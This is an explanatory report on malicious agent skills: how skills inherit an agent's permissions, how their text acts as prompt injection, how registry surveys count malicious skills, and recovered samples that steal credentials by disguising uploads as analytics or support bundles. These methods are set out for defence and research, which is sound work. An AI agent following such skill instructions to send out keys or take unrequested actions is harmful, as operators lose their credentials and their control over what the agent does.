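# Malicious agent skills from untrusted sources: data theft, unintended tool use and altered actions

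## What an agent skill is and what installing one permits

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, metadata and optional code that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. An agent here means a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and call other tools. A skill lets someone write down a procedure once, such as a house style or a monthly reporting routine, instead of explaining it in every conversation. Publishers also share skills with strangers through registries, which are public sites that host or index skills. The person or organisation that installs a skill is the operator, and the agent acts with the operator's permissions. Most security questions about skills concern what a publisher can do with those permissions.

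Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format on 16 October 2025 in an announcement, *Introducing Claude Skills*, and a design post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). It published the format as an open standard on 18 December. OpenAI added skills to its coding agent, Codex, the same month (TechBriefly, *openai launches skills in codex*, 2025). By June 2026 the Agent Skills home page listed 37 products that support the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, so the same skill folder can now work in agents from competing companies. The standard is short, and the day after its release the software developer Simon Willison called it "quite heavily under-specified" in *Agent Skills* (2025). It doesn't specify where a skill's code runs or what that code can access, so both depend on the agent program.

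### The parts of a skill and how an agent loads them

A skill needs little more than a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, with metadata at the top. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two metadata fields: a name of at most 64 characters, and a description of at most 1,024 characters that should cover what the skill does and when to use it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Skills* gives a small example, csv-insights, which summarises spreadsheet files and writes a report.

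The body follows the metadata and contains prose instructions for the model. For a spreadsheet summariser, the body might contain instructions to open the file, check the column headings, total the numeric columns and write a page of findings. The specification does not restrict the format of this text. The publisher can also add other files, including reference documents (such as the company's definition of an active customer), report templates, and scripts for the arithmetic, since a program adds up a column more reliably than a language model.

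Neither required field has to state what the skill will access. A publisher can use an optional field to mention that the skill needs network access, but most skills omit it. Someone who reads the listing for a summariser therefore sees only what its publisher chose to write, which need not include the files its script opens. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a security analysis of the format, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this as the format's distinctive weakness. An agent program may confine a skill to a sandbox (a restricted environment), but neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether the restrictions are adequate, because the publisher doesn't have to state what the skill needs.

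Agents load a skill's contents in stages, a design that Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. This saves space, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. The metadata takes about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill, while the full instructions can take as many as 5,000.

| What the agent loads | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata: name and description | At startup, for every installed skill | The model, every session; the operator, if they look at the listing |
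| Body of SKILL.md | When a request matches the description | The model; the operator only by opening the file |
| Reference files | When the instructions point to them | The model; the operator only by opening the file |
| Scripts | When the instructions call for them | Often neither: the computer runs the code and the model gets the output |

Suppose the operator asks for a summary of October's sales file. The model compares the request with the skill descriptions it already has, chooses csv-insights, reads SKILL.md, perhaps opens the note on customer definitions, runs the script and writes the report. The operator can also name the skill, but the model usually chooses. The operator can read every file in the folder beforehand but doesn't have to. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for makers of agent programs, advises letting the model read skill folders without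 asking for confirmation, to avoid a dialog for each bundled file, which it says would interrupt the work.

Scripts are the least visible part of a skill. Anthropic's current documentation, *Agent Skills*, says that when Claude runs a script, only the output enters the model's context (the text it has in view), not the code. That output may be a single line reporting success. If the operator has not read the script, quite possibly nobody but its author has. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the user's own computer, a SKILL.md file can also contain commands that the program runs before the model sees the text, so the model receives the results in place of the commands. Anthropic provides a setting that turns this off.

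A skill's instructions also remain after the task that loaded them is finished. In Claude Code, the body of a skill stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, and when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it re-attaches the beginning of recently used skills. A line in csv-insights can still be in the model's context an hour later, when the operator has moved on to answering email.

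### Whose permissions apply

A skill gets its permissions from the agent that loads it, as *TRUSS* (2026), a paper on generating skills automatically, explains. For a coding agent on someone's own machine, these may include access to sensitive files and the ability to run programs under that person's account. According to Anthropic's documentation, skills in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the computer. A script in the summariser could open the sales file and anything else the operator's account can open, unless a permission rule or a sandbox blocks it.

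A skill can do much less in a hosted container, an isolated environment on a vendor's servers. Skills that run through Anthropic's programming interface have no network access and cannot install new software. A malicious summariser in that container could still misreport the totals, but its script could not send the spreadsheet anywhere by itself. In Anthropic's web application, claude.ai, skills have full, partial or no network access depending on the settings. OpenAI offers both a hosted container and a local mode.

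An agent running locally may also have restricted access. A March 2026 copy of the documentation for OpenAI's *Codex* describes a default in which network access is off and the operating system confines the agent, typically to the current project folder. Claude Code has also gained isolation modes since the skill format was released. The user's own permissions are therefore a common upper limit on what a skill can do. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that any claim about what a skill can reach applies to a particular deployment, since the same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox on one Anthropic product and with full local privileges on another.

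The optional allowed-tools field in a skill's metadata lists tools that the specification describes as "pre-approved to run". In Claude Code, the agent can use those tools without asking the operator while the skill is active, and every other tool remains callable under the usual rules. A longer list therefore lets the agent use more tools without approval, at least in Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation warns that a skill can grant itself broad tool access this way. The field is easy to misread as a list of the only tools a skill may use, and Red Hat, the software company, recommended it in a March 2026 article as a way to limit the tools available to the agent.

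An operator can also install skills without meaning to. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, *Agent Skills*, says that the program looks for skills in the folder where the operator starts it and in each folder above, up to the root of the project. Claude Code does much the same. A project copied from a stranger can therefore bring skills with it, and the guide for agent makers suggests loading them only after the operator has marked the project as trusted.

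### How a skill differs from a tool server

The other common way to extend an agent is a tool server, a separate program that offers a set of named operations. The agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from November 2024 for connecting AI programs to outside services. A spreadsheet server might offer one operation to return rows from a sheet and another to add a row. The model fills in the sheet name and row numbers, and the server carries out the operation. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* describes MCP as the connection to a service and a skill as the knowledge of how to use it, and recommends combining them.

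The security difference comes from the form of what the publisher supplies. Li and colleagues argue that typed operations preserve a partial boundary between instructions and data, because the model calls them with defined parameters and does not have to interpret free prose. A skill's body is free prose, and it can direct the agent to use any tool the agent already has, including a mail or database connection that the operator set up for another purpose.

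Tool servers can also be unsafe, because they too may run locally with the user's access, and their publishers can release them without mandatory review. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which instructions inside one server's tool description redirected the agent's use of a trusted tool from another server.

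*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, points out that a malicious software package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, whereas a malicious skill runs during a task the user asked for. The skill's author can present harmful steps as part of that task, so that reading credentials looks like setting up a login.

Relying on prose also has a drawback for the attacker, because the model may ignore or refuse a harmful instruction. Anthropic reminds users that an instruction in a skill is "a request, not a guarantee", since the model interprets it and the outcome can vary. The company means this as advice for people writing safety rules, but it applies equally to harmful instructions. Once a script is running, it doesn't depend on the model's compliance. Neither does a hook, a command that the agent program runs automatically at set moments,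 such as before or after each tool call. Claude Code allows a skill to define its own hooks.

### Prompt injection and the standing of a skill's text

Prompt injection is text that someone places where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the operator's. The usual example is a sentence in a web page or email that the agent opens. Red Hat describes the fault as a model interpreting input as an instruction when it was intended as data. Programmers dealt with a similar problem in databases by passing commands and data separately, but no comparable control reliably separates the two inside a language model's prompt.

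Skills make an attacker's job easier because the agent is supposed to follow them. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the model typically treats every line of a skill as an instruction, so a defence that looks for instructions in data cannot single out the malicious ones. An attacker who hides text in a web page may need many attempts to find wording that the model obeys, whereas a line in SKILL.md arrives as part of a procedure that the operator chose to install. The wording of a line is also often not enough to tell whether it is hostile. An instruction to send the finished summary to a certain address is routine if the address belongs to the operator's finance department, but theft if it belongs to the skill's publisher.

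How much priority a skill's text gets depends partly on where the vendor puts it in the prompt. A prompt has a system part, which the product's maker normally controls, and a user part for what the user asks. The system part generally takes precedence. According to OpenAI's API documentation as of November 2026, a skill's name, description and file path go into the user part, and its full instructions have the same priority as other user input. According to Anthropic's documentation from the same month, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt at startup, and the body enters the context later, when Claude reads the file.

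Both arrangements give a skill's publisher more influence over the model than a web page's author would normally have. Under OpenAI's, the publisher's instructions have the same priority as the operator's own request. Under Anthropic's, up to 1,024 characters of the publisher's description are in the system prompt in every session, including sessions that never use the skill. Neither company could probably avoid this entirely, because a skill works only if the model follows its instructions.

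### Three kinds of harm

Exfiltration means sending data to a destination the operator did not approve. The summariser's script could total the columns correctly and also upload the spreadsheet, or the operator's saved passwords, to a server that the publisher controls. An unintended tool chain is a sequence of tool calls that the skill triggers and the operator did not request. For example, the operator asks for a summary, and the agent also searches a mailbox, opens the attachments and installs another program. An altered action looks like the one the operator requested but differs in its content, recipient or side effects. For example, the operator asks the agent to email the summary to a manager, and the agent sends it with one figure changed.

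These categories overlap. Adding a hidden second recipient to an email, for example, both alters an action and exfiltrates data. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills on public registries, instead lists the attackers' objectives as data theft, agent hijacking and persistence, which means keeping a foothold after the task ends. Data theft corresponds to exfiltration. Hijacking covers all unauthorised actions, so a count of hijacking cases does not separate unintended tool chains from altered actions. The study also distinguishes code-level attacks, which are in bundled scripts, from instruction-level attacks, which are in the text of SKILL.md and work only if the model follows them.

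### Malicious skills and careless ones

An operator can suffer much the same loss from a skill whose author meant no harm. Gandhi and colleagues define a malicious skill as one in which an adversary deliberately embeds harmful instructions or code, and a vulnerable skill as one with a security weakness but no harmful intent. A typical weakness is an instruction to act on a web page's contents without checking them, which lets whoever writes the page control the agent. They examined 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, and three analysts confirmed 53 weaknesses of this general kind in 23 of the repositories.

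Skills written by two careful authors can create a weakness when they are installed together. In a scenario from the same paper, a backup skill copies the operator's access keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by someone else uploads recent files from that folder to a public site when it prepares a support request. Both skills have a legitimate purpose, and nobody has tampered with either, but an attacker who gets the agent to read a hostile web page can make it run one after the other and expose the keys publicly. Gandhi and colleagues found two real combinations with this structure in their sample, including a skill that retrieves conversation history and another that posts messages on Slack.

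Studies differ in which skills they count as dangerous, and their figures are hard to interpret without knowing each study's definition. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) lists three types of adversary, which are malicious authors, attackers who take over a previously honest skill, and negligent developers. *Do Not Mention This to the User* excludes negligence and counts only skills whose malicious behaviour its researchers verified. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates whether a skill is meant to cause harm from how much it could reach if something went wrong. A single safety verdict tends to merge the two, although a well-meant skill with access to everything scores badly only on reach.

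Intent is difficult to establish from a file. A flagged skill matches a suspicious pattern, whether or not it does any harm. The term "confirmed malicious skill" is best kept for skills that someone has judged deliberately harmful after observing their behaviour or reviewing their contents by hand.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic warn about

Both companies have published warnings about these risks. Anthropic's launch announcement told users to "stick to trusted sources" because skills let Claude run code, and the design post warned that malicious skills may direct Claude to "exfiltrate data and take unintended actions". The current documentation is stricter. It counts only skills that users wrote themselves or got from Anthropic as trusted, and compares adding a skill to installing software. For any other skill, it recommends reading every file in the folder, including images, and looking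 for network calls or file access that don't fit the stated purpose. It warns in particular about skills that fetch material from web addresses, because a skill that was safe when reviewed can become unsafe if that material changes.

OpenAI tells developers who build products on its models to treat skills as "privileged code and instructions", to inspect each one, and to require explicit approval before any action that writes data or has a large effect. It also advises against letting consumers pick skills freely from an open catalogue, citing risks that include data exfiltration and destructive actions.

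The advice is sound, but it leaves operators to do nearly all the checking and doesn't fit well with how people obtain skills. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, the built-in installer can download skills from other repositories. Anthropic has begun to do some of the checking itself. Its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes an automatic review of third-party skills for organisations on its Enterprise plan, and warns that a helpful-looking file could be built to "quietly misuse the access it's given". The review does not cover skills that developers upload through the programming interface. Public registries now hold hundreds of thousands of skills, almost all of which Anthropic's definition of a trusted source would exclude if taken literally. According to Li and colleagues, the major registries require no security review before publication.

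## How many published skills are malicious: registry surveys

Since January 2026, research groups and security companies have repeatedly collected and examined listed skills to find out how many are malicious. Their figures range from 0.16% to about 17%, and one count that includes merely suspicious skills exceeds 30%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the groups counted different things.

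### A survey of 98,380 skills

*Do Not Mention This to the User* has one of the strictest standards of proof among the large surveys. It covers 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two registries, skills.rest (25,187) and skillsmp.com (73,193). Both registries mainly index skills from public GitHub repositories. The survey therefore leaves out private repositories, skills that people share directly and the vendors' own collections. It also leaves out ClawHub, the main registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, which most of the other surveys examined.

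The researchers first searched for 14 patterns that had appeared in documented attacks or security guidelines, such as code that reads stored passwords or sends data to an outside address, and text that tells the agent to disregard its user. They searched scripts using fixed text patterns, and added a language model, GPT-5.2, for the prose in SKILL.md because its wording varies too much for fixed patterns. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection.

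They then ran every candidate in an isolated container that held decoy access keys, which no legitimate program has a reason to send anywhere. They started each skill several times, using its documented entry points and requests that GPT-5.2 had written from its description, and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. They stopped execution after 60 seconds, by which time 762 skills had done something suspicious, such as sending out a decoy key, contacting an undocumented address or unpacking hidden code.

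Two authors independently reviewed all 762 skills, comparing the logs and code with each skill's documentation. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both rated it at least probably malicious. This left 157 skills, or 3.7% of the candidates and 0.16% of the whole collection. The reviewers rarely disagreed. The paper reports 94.5% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (a measure that discounts chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). It also mentions nine disagreements, which the two settled by looking at further evidence together. Nine disagreements among 762 skills would mean almost 99% agreement, so the 94.5% presumably refers to a smaller set.

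The rate of malicious skills was 0.08% on skills.rest and 0.19% on skillsmp.com. A single publisher on skillsmp.com, with 85 of the 157 malicious skills, accounts for the difference. Without that publisher, the rate there falls to 0.07%.

The authors reported all 157 skills to the registries, which took down 147 before the authors submitted the paper and later "removed or deindexed" the rest. The authors treat this as independent confirmation of their judgments. It is weak confirmation, because a registry loses little by delisting a skill that security researchers have complained about. Dropping an entry from an index also does not delete the GitHub repository behind it.

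The paper also reports 99.6% precision for the whole procedure, meaning that almost every skill it labels malicious is malicious. The test set consisted of 150 skills from the confirmed group and 150 that had matched no pattern, so it largely left out hard cases, such as a legitimate password manager that looks like a password thief.

### Dormant triggers and the meaning of 0.16%

A 60-second sandbox test can miss malicious behavior. To estimate what they had missed, the authors reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious. They classed 1.9% as real attacks that work across several sessions, which a one-session test cannot catch, and 4.9% as legitimate security tools. They write that the remaining 93.2% "contained dormant triggers" that the sandbox had not activated. The same percentage of all 4,130 candidates would be about 3,850 skills. If all of these were malicious,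 the malicious share of the two registries would be about 4.1% instead of 0.16%.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* refers to dormant triggers in its main text, but an appendix calls the same skills "dormant malware" and describes payloads that wait for a certain time, a production server or a later session. These are different claims, because a dormant trigger is literally just a condition that the test did not meet, and ordinary software has many such conditions. A deployment skill might read an access key only when it runs on a production server, and a backup skill might upload files only at night. Both could match one of the 14 patterns and would do nothing in a one-minute test. Whether either is malicious depends on what the code does once the condition is met, and on whose behalf.

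Several details in the paper count against reading the 93.2% as malware. The authors say they built the sandbox because pattern matching cannot reliably separate malicious intent from normal functions. Yet if the appendix were right, about 95% of the skills that matched a pattern would be malicious, and pattern matching alone would have been an excellent detector. Another appendix says the unconfirmed candidates include "an unknown number" of dormant threats, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 93.2%. The authors also reported 157 skills to the registries, but not the roughly 385 others they had read and classified as dormant.

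The figures for the 762 suspicious skills are also inconsistent with the sample. The reviewers did not confirm 605 of them, and they describe most of those as benign tools, such as penetration-testing utilities and credential managers. These 605 are among the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, so at least 7% of that group should be benign, compared with 4.9% in the sample. Even that minimum assumes that all 3,525 candidates that did nothing suspicious in the sandbox were malicious, which would be strange if most of the 605 that did behave suspiciously were benign.

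The categories probably explain much of this. The reviewers sorted the whole sample into dormant triggers, legitimate security tools and missed attacks, which left no category for an ordinary skill that matched a pattern by accident, such as a weather skill that reads its own access key from the computer's settings. The 4,287 pattern matches must have included such skills, and the reviewers most likely put them in the dormant category.

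Some of the 3,850 are probably malicious anyway. One confirmed malicious skill downloads a second program only when it runs on a production machine, with administrator rights and outside working hours. A skill that waits for such conditions could easily pass a one-minute test, and the paper gives no way to tell how many did.

The 0.16% is best read as a lower bound. It is the share of skills on two GitHub-based registries in January 2026 that matched a known pattern, did something visibly suspicious within a minute and convinced two reviewers. The sample also contained eight missed attacks, which scale to about 78 skills and raise the rate to 0.24%, but with so few cases the true number of missed attacks could easily be half or double that. The malicious rate among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern is also unknown. The researchers checked about 160 of these while assembling their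 test set, and replaced 12 because the reviewers disagreed. That check was too small to rule out a malicious rate of 1%, or about 940 more skills. A figure of 4% still looks much too high on this evidence, but nobody has shown that the true rate is close to 0.16%.

### Snyk's survey of ClawHub

At the start of February 2026, researchers publicised ClawHavoc, a campaign of malicious uploads to ClawHub. The security company Snyk was surveying the registry that week. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, describe a scan of 3,984 skills as of 3 February, from a historical copy of ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. Their scanner combines language models with fixed rules. Its three critical categories are prompt injection, malicious code and downloads from suspicious sources.

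The scanner raised at least one critical flag on 534 skills, or 13.4%. About 37% had at least one flag of any kind, some for practices that are risky but not hostile, such as handling passwords carelessly. The team then reviewed flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9% of the total), including skills that installed malware, stole credentials or sent data out. Eight of the 76 were still available on ClawHub when the report came out on 5 February.

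The team says it did not have time to review everything its scanner had flagged. The 458 skills with a critical flag and no confirmation therefore include both skills that reviewers cleared and skills that nobody had looked at, and the report does not give the number in each group. The 76 also includes duplicates, because the team counted a skill again whenever someone had republished it under another name or account. The team found that one party had generated more than 40 skills on the same pattern. There were probably well over 76 malicious listings, though the number of distinct attacks may have been well under 76.

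*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Snyk's blog post on the survey with a title that includes "Prompt Injection in 36%". In the technical report, however, 36.8% is the share of skills with any issue, and the prompt injection detector flagged only 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

Snyk's two samples gave very different results:

| What the scanner looked for | ClawHub, all skills | skills.sh, top 100 |
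|---|---|---|
| Suspicious downloads (critical) | 10.9% | 0% |
| Malicious code (critical) | 5.3% | 0% |
| Prompt injection (critical) | 2.6% | 0% |
| Careless handling of credentials | 7.1% | 5% |
| Use of untrusted outside content | 17.7% | 9% |

The comparison does not show that skills.sh is the safer registry, because it sets every skill on the other registry, including unused ones uploaded the day before, against only the most popular skills on skills.sh. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues express the same reservation. According to a later web version of their report, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, skills.sh has more than a million skills, so the top 100 are about one in ten thousand. Comparing the top 100 on each registry, or random samples from both, would have been more useful.

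The result suggests that heavily used skills are less likely to be openly malicious than the average listing, but 100 skills is a small group. If 2% of popular skills deserved a critical flag, a group of 100 would contain none about one time in eight.

### Other published rates

Two other security companies examined OpenClaw skills at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues report that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that around 17% of the OpenClaw skills its researchers analysed in the first week of February were malicious.

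Zhao and colleagues surveyed the 66,157 skills they could collect from ClawHub as of 20 April. Their program translates a skill's prose instructions into simple code-like statements, then traces how data moves through those statements and the bundled scripts together. It flagged 2,473 skills as possibly malicious. The team ran all of them in isolated environments with fake credentials, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed that 627 were malicious. This survey's method is the closest match to that of the January survey of skills.rest and skillsmp.com.

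*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) uses the safety labels already available on ClawHub. More than 30% of the 26,502 skills it covers were labeled suspicious or malicious. The largest survey with a published result is from the security company ESET (2026). Its threat report for the first half of the year counts 25,000 suspicious and over 3,000 malicious skills among 900,000 from "popular repositories".

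| Survey | Registry and date (2026) | Share of skills | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | 0.16% (157 of 98,380) | Observed behaviour and two reviewers |
| Koi Security, cited by Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, late January | 11.9% (341 of 2,857) | Company audit |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk), confirmed | ClawHub and skills.sh top 100, 3 February | 1.9% (76 of 3,984) | Manual review of some flagged skills |
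| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk), flagged | As above | 13.4% (534 of 3,984) | Critical flag from a scanner |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, first week of February | About 17% | Company analysis of malicious behaviour |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | ClawHub, published in April | Over 30% of 26,502 | Platform labels, including "suspicious" |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, 20 April | 0.95% (627 of 66,157) | Program, sandbox run and manual review |
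| ESET | Several repositories, March to May | About 0.3% (over 3,000 of 900,000) | Skills that ESET classed as malicious |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread comes from mixing flagged skills with confirmed ones. A reader could quote 1.9%, 13.4% or 37% from Snyk's survey alone. There is also no standard ratio for converting flagged counts into confirmed ones. Manual review confirmed about one candidate in 27 in the January survey and one in four in the April survey of ClawHub. *MalSkills* (2026), which describes a detection tool tested on seven registries, reports 400 confirmed out of 620 flagged, or nearly two in three. These ratios depend on how readily each tool flags skills, so the 30% from the platform labels could correspond to almost any number of malicious skills.

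The confirmed rates for ClawHub also differ, from 0.95% to 11.9%, and here the survey date matters most. Between Koi's audit and the April survey, the number of skills grew about 23-fold, while the number of malicious skills found less than doubled. The 341 malicious skills Koi found would have made up 0.5% of the April collection. The malicious share could therefore have dropped from about 12% to about 1% without anyone removing a single malicious skill. ESET reports a similar dilution between March and May, when the number of skills it had scanned grew from 60,000, about 600 of them malicious, to almost 900,000, over 3,000 of them malicious. The malicious count rose fivefold, but the share fell from 1% to about 0.3%.

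Snyk's 1.9% and Koi's 11.9% are only days apart, so the gap between them probably comes from Snyk's unfinished review rather than from the dates. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills, close to the share that Koi called malicious. *MalSkillBench* suggests that these are largely the same skills, since 86.3% of 703 malicious skills that its researchers collected from ClawHub told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The malicious share of ClawHub that week was therefore probably nearer 10% than 2%.

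#### Copies from a few publishers

A few accounts can change these percentages a lot, because copying a skill takes almost no effort. Two publishers supplied 88% of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Without those two accounts, 75 malicious skills remain, or 0.11% of the registry. Without its largest publisher, the January survey's rate is 0.07%. The two rates are close, even though the surveys covered different registries three months apart.

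Other counts of OpenClaw skills also trace many of the malicious ones to a few accounts. Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* links a single user to 199 of the fake skills in Bitdefender's research. Li and colleagues report that the security company Antiy traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which uploaded 677. A high percentage of malicious skills on ClawHub in early February therefore mostly reflects how many a few accounts had uploaded.

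The copies still matter because each is another listing that an operator may find in a search. Excluding the biggest offenders after the fact will also lower any estimate of the malicious share. But a registry can quickly delete everything a mass uploader has published. By 15 July, ClawHub had removed everything from the two dominant publishers, and Zhao and colleagues could identify only 23 of their 627 skills still on the registry. The scattered remainder, around one skill in a thousand, may better indicate the background level on a registry that responds to reports, though two surveys are limited evidence.

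#### Different definitions of malicious

The surveys also differ in what they count as malicious. ESET's malicious category includes skills for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test its defences, though it notes that such tools have legitimate uses for authorised defenders. The January survey classed penetration-testing tools as benign. ESET also lists as malicious a skill that scores videos through Google's Gemini service, because its author could later change it to steal the user's access key. In an earlier article, ESET had described what appears to be the same skill as a grey area.

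Antiy's *ClawHavoc* notes that some of the samples it counts contain no malicious code in the traditional sense, only phishing text with links. Counting them is reasonable, since the text can do damage when an agent or a person follows it. But it means that ESET's 0.3% and the January survey's 0.16% do not measure the same thing.

#### Samples that do not represent a registry

Some collections represent any registry poorly because of how the skills were gathered. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. The malicious share of such a set describes only the submissions, because it depends on who submits skills and why. It rises if people send in only the skills that worry them, and falls if a registry sends in every new upload.

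Deliberate sampling causes a similar problem. *Beyond Maliciousness* scanned 6,309 listings from skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August 2026, selecting them by popularity band and favoring the middle of the range. The paper warns that these bands describe its sample, not the registries. Publishers in the sample also averaged 4.1 listings on skillsmp and 1.7 on ClawHub, so a single publisher's habits weigh more heavily in the skillsmp results.

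#### Figures that have lost their denominator

A frequently repeated figure is that roughly 20% of ClawHub was malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives this as "over 800" skills and credits the technology company Cisco, while *SkillGate* (2026) gives it as 1,184. At 20%, those counts imply registries of about 4,000 and 5,900 skills, so they cannot both be right for a registry of one size. Zhao and colleagues cite later reporting of more than 824 malicious skills when ClawHub had passed 10,700, which is under 8%. The 20% figure may come from dividing a later count of malicious skills by the registry's size at the start of February, when Snyk's whole survey covered 3,984 skills. It is best not to use the figure unless someone can identify the two numbers that produced it.

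Counts of malicious skills that omit the registry's total size are safer to quote but harder to interpret. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the security company Acronis. A count of 575 would be about a fifth of the registry that Koi audited, but less than 1% of the registry as it was in April.

### What a registry survey cannot show

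All of these surveys count skills, not operators who lost anything. A listed skill does no harm until someone installs it and an agent uses it, but a malicious skill with no users adds as much to the percentage as one with a hundred thousand.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity had found one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims could be far smaller, because one person or automated system can download a skill many times. The attackers had also cloned existing skills and added the malicious code later, so some of the downloads may have been of a harmless version. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download figures, and Li and colleagues describe attackers doing so during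 ClawHavoc to appear above legitimate skills in the listings.

The rates also don't give the odds that an operator's next installation is malicious, because operators don't choose skills at random. Someone who installs only well-known skills probably faces a lower risk than the registry average, if Snyk's top 100 is any guide, although inflated popularity can undo that advantage. The risk is probably higher than average for someone searching for cryptocurrency tools, the category Bitdefender found attackers abused most.

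A survey also describes the registry only on the day of collection. The number of skills had grown 12.6 times since the snapshot in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, by its authors' later count. Deleting a skill's listing does not by itself delete the copies people have already installed, and no registry survey can measure how many of those copies are still in use.

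## Recovered skills that send data out

A skill needs three things to steal data: data the agent can reach, an instruction or script that collects it, and a route to someone the operator did not approve. Most recovered samples look fairly simple once a reader has found these parts.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes an OpenClaw skill listed as a weather tool. The skill fetches the forecast, but it also opens the settings file where OpenClaw users typically keep the access keys for their model provider and other accounts. It then sends the file's contents to an outside web address along with the forecast. The operator sees the correct weather, and the publisher gets keys that work immediately. The theft would have failed if the operator had kept the keys where the agent couldn't read them, or had run the script in a container without network access.

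The parts can also be in different files. In an example from *MalSkills*, SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle for a connection problem. A configuration file adds the operator's cloud credentials to the bundle and gives the upload address, and a script sends it. Each file looks like ordinary support work, so a reader has to trace the data through all three to see that the credentials leave the machine. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found a script inside a skill's logo, an image in a format that can contain code. If a browser component displays the logo, the script collects cookies and other stored session data and sends them out.

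### What the skills take

Skills that send data out usually target passwords, access keys and login tokens (strings that work in place of a password). The malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* also look for email addresses, and some look for tokens specific to Anthropic or GitHub accounts.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills from three registries and confirmed 82 malicious ones that posed as ordinary tools. They classed 35 of these as credential theft and four as conversation surveillance, in which the skill intercepts every message the user writes. One skill offered to back up credentials securely but uploaded the operator's private key files. Another posed as a cryptocurrency trading assistant and sent out the operator's personal details.

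A deployment helper from the same study hid much less. It searched the whole project for passwords, keys and cloud account files and uploaded them to a destination labelled "team shared storage". Its description stated that it would run from start to finish without asking for approval. Comparing a skill's description with its behaviour exposes a weather tool that reads access keys, but it is less useful for this helper because the main undisclosed fact was who owned the storage.

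Studies differ widely on the share of malicious skills that steal data. *MalSkills* labels 359 of its 400 confirmed skills (90%) as data theft. *MalSkillBench* labels only 51 of its 703 skills (7%) as data or credential theft, and 609 as malware delivery. Much of the gap probably comes from labelling. A skill that installs a password-stealing program can reasonably go in either category, and *MalSkillBench* treats delivery as a means of causing some other harm. It also reports that 247 of its 703 skills target cryptocurrency wallets or related secrets, so many of the deliveries probably end in theft.

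### Flow Nexus and the question of intent

Flow Nexus, a workflow automation skill described in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, shows why theft is hard to recognise from a single action. It searches the folders where people usually keep login keys and cloud credentials, and collects credentials from environment variables (settings that programs read when they run). It then sends what it finds to a fixed address presented as an analytics service.

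Neither step proves malice by itself. Reading an environment variable is a normal way for a program to get its own access key, and many programs send usage statistics to an analytics service. The problem is that Flow Nexus sends the operator's login keys to an analytics service, which has no use for them.

A skill that collects a key and sends it out may be legitimate, since any skill that logs in to an online service has to do both. Chen and colleagues ran skills with marked fake keys and found 1,099 that regularly passed on or exposed a key in ordinary use but did not leak one when an attacker asked for it in text. Their reviewers judged 907 of these benign because the transmission was declared and necessary. A reviewer therefore has to check who receives the key and whether the task requires sending it.

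*Do Not Mention This to the User* also measures how often the two steps occur together in its 157 malicious skills:

| | Sends data to an outside address | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Collects credentials | 58 | 43 |
| Does not | 21 | 35 |

Of the 101 skills that collect credentials, 58 (57%) also send data out, compared with 21 of the other 56 (38%). The first rate is about 1.5 times the second. The paper describes the result as 2.2 times "more likely", but that confuses odds with probability. The odds are 58 to 43 for the collecting skills and 21 to 35 for the others, a ratio that the paper reports as 2.24. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two steps were unrelated. In that case, about 51 skills would have both, so the observed 58 is not a large excess.

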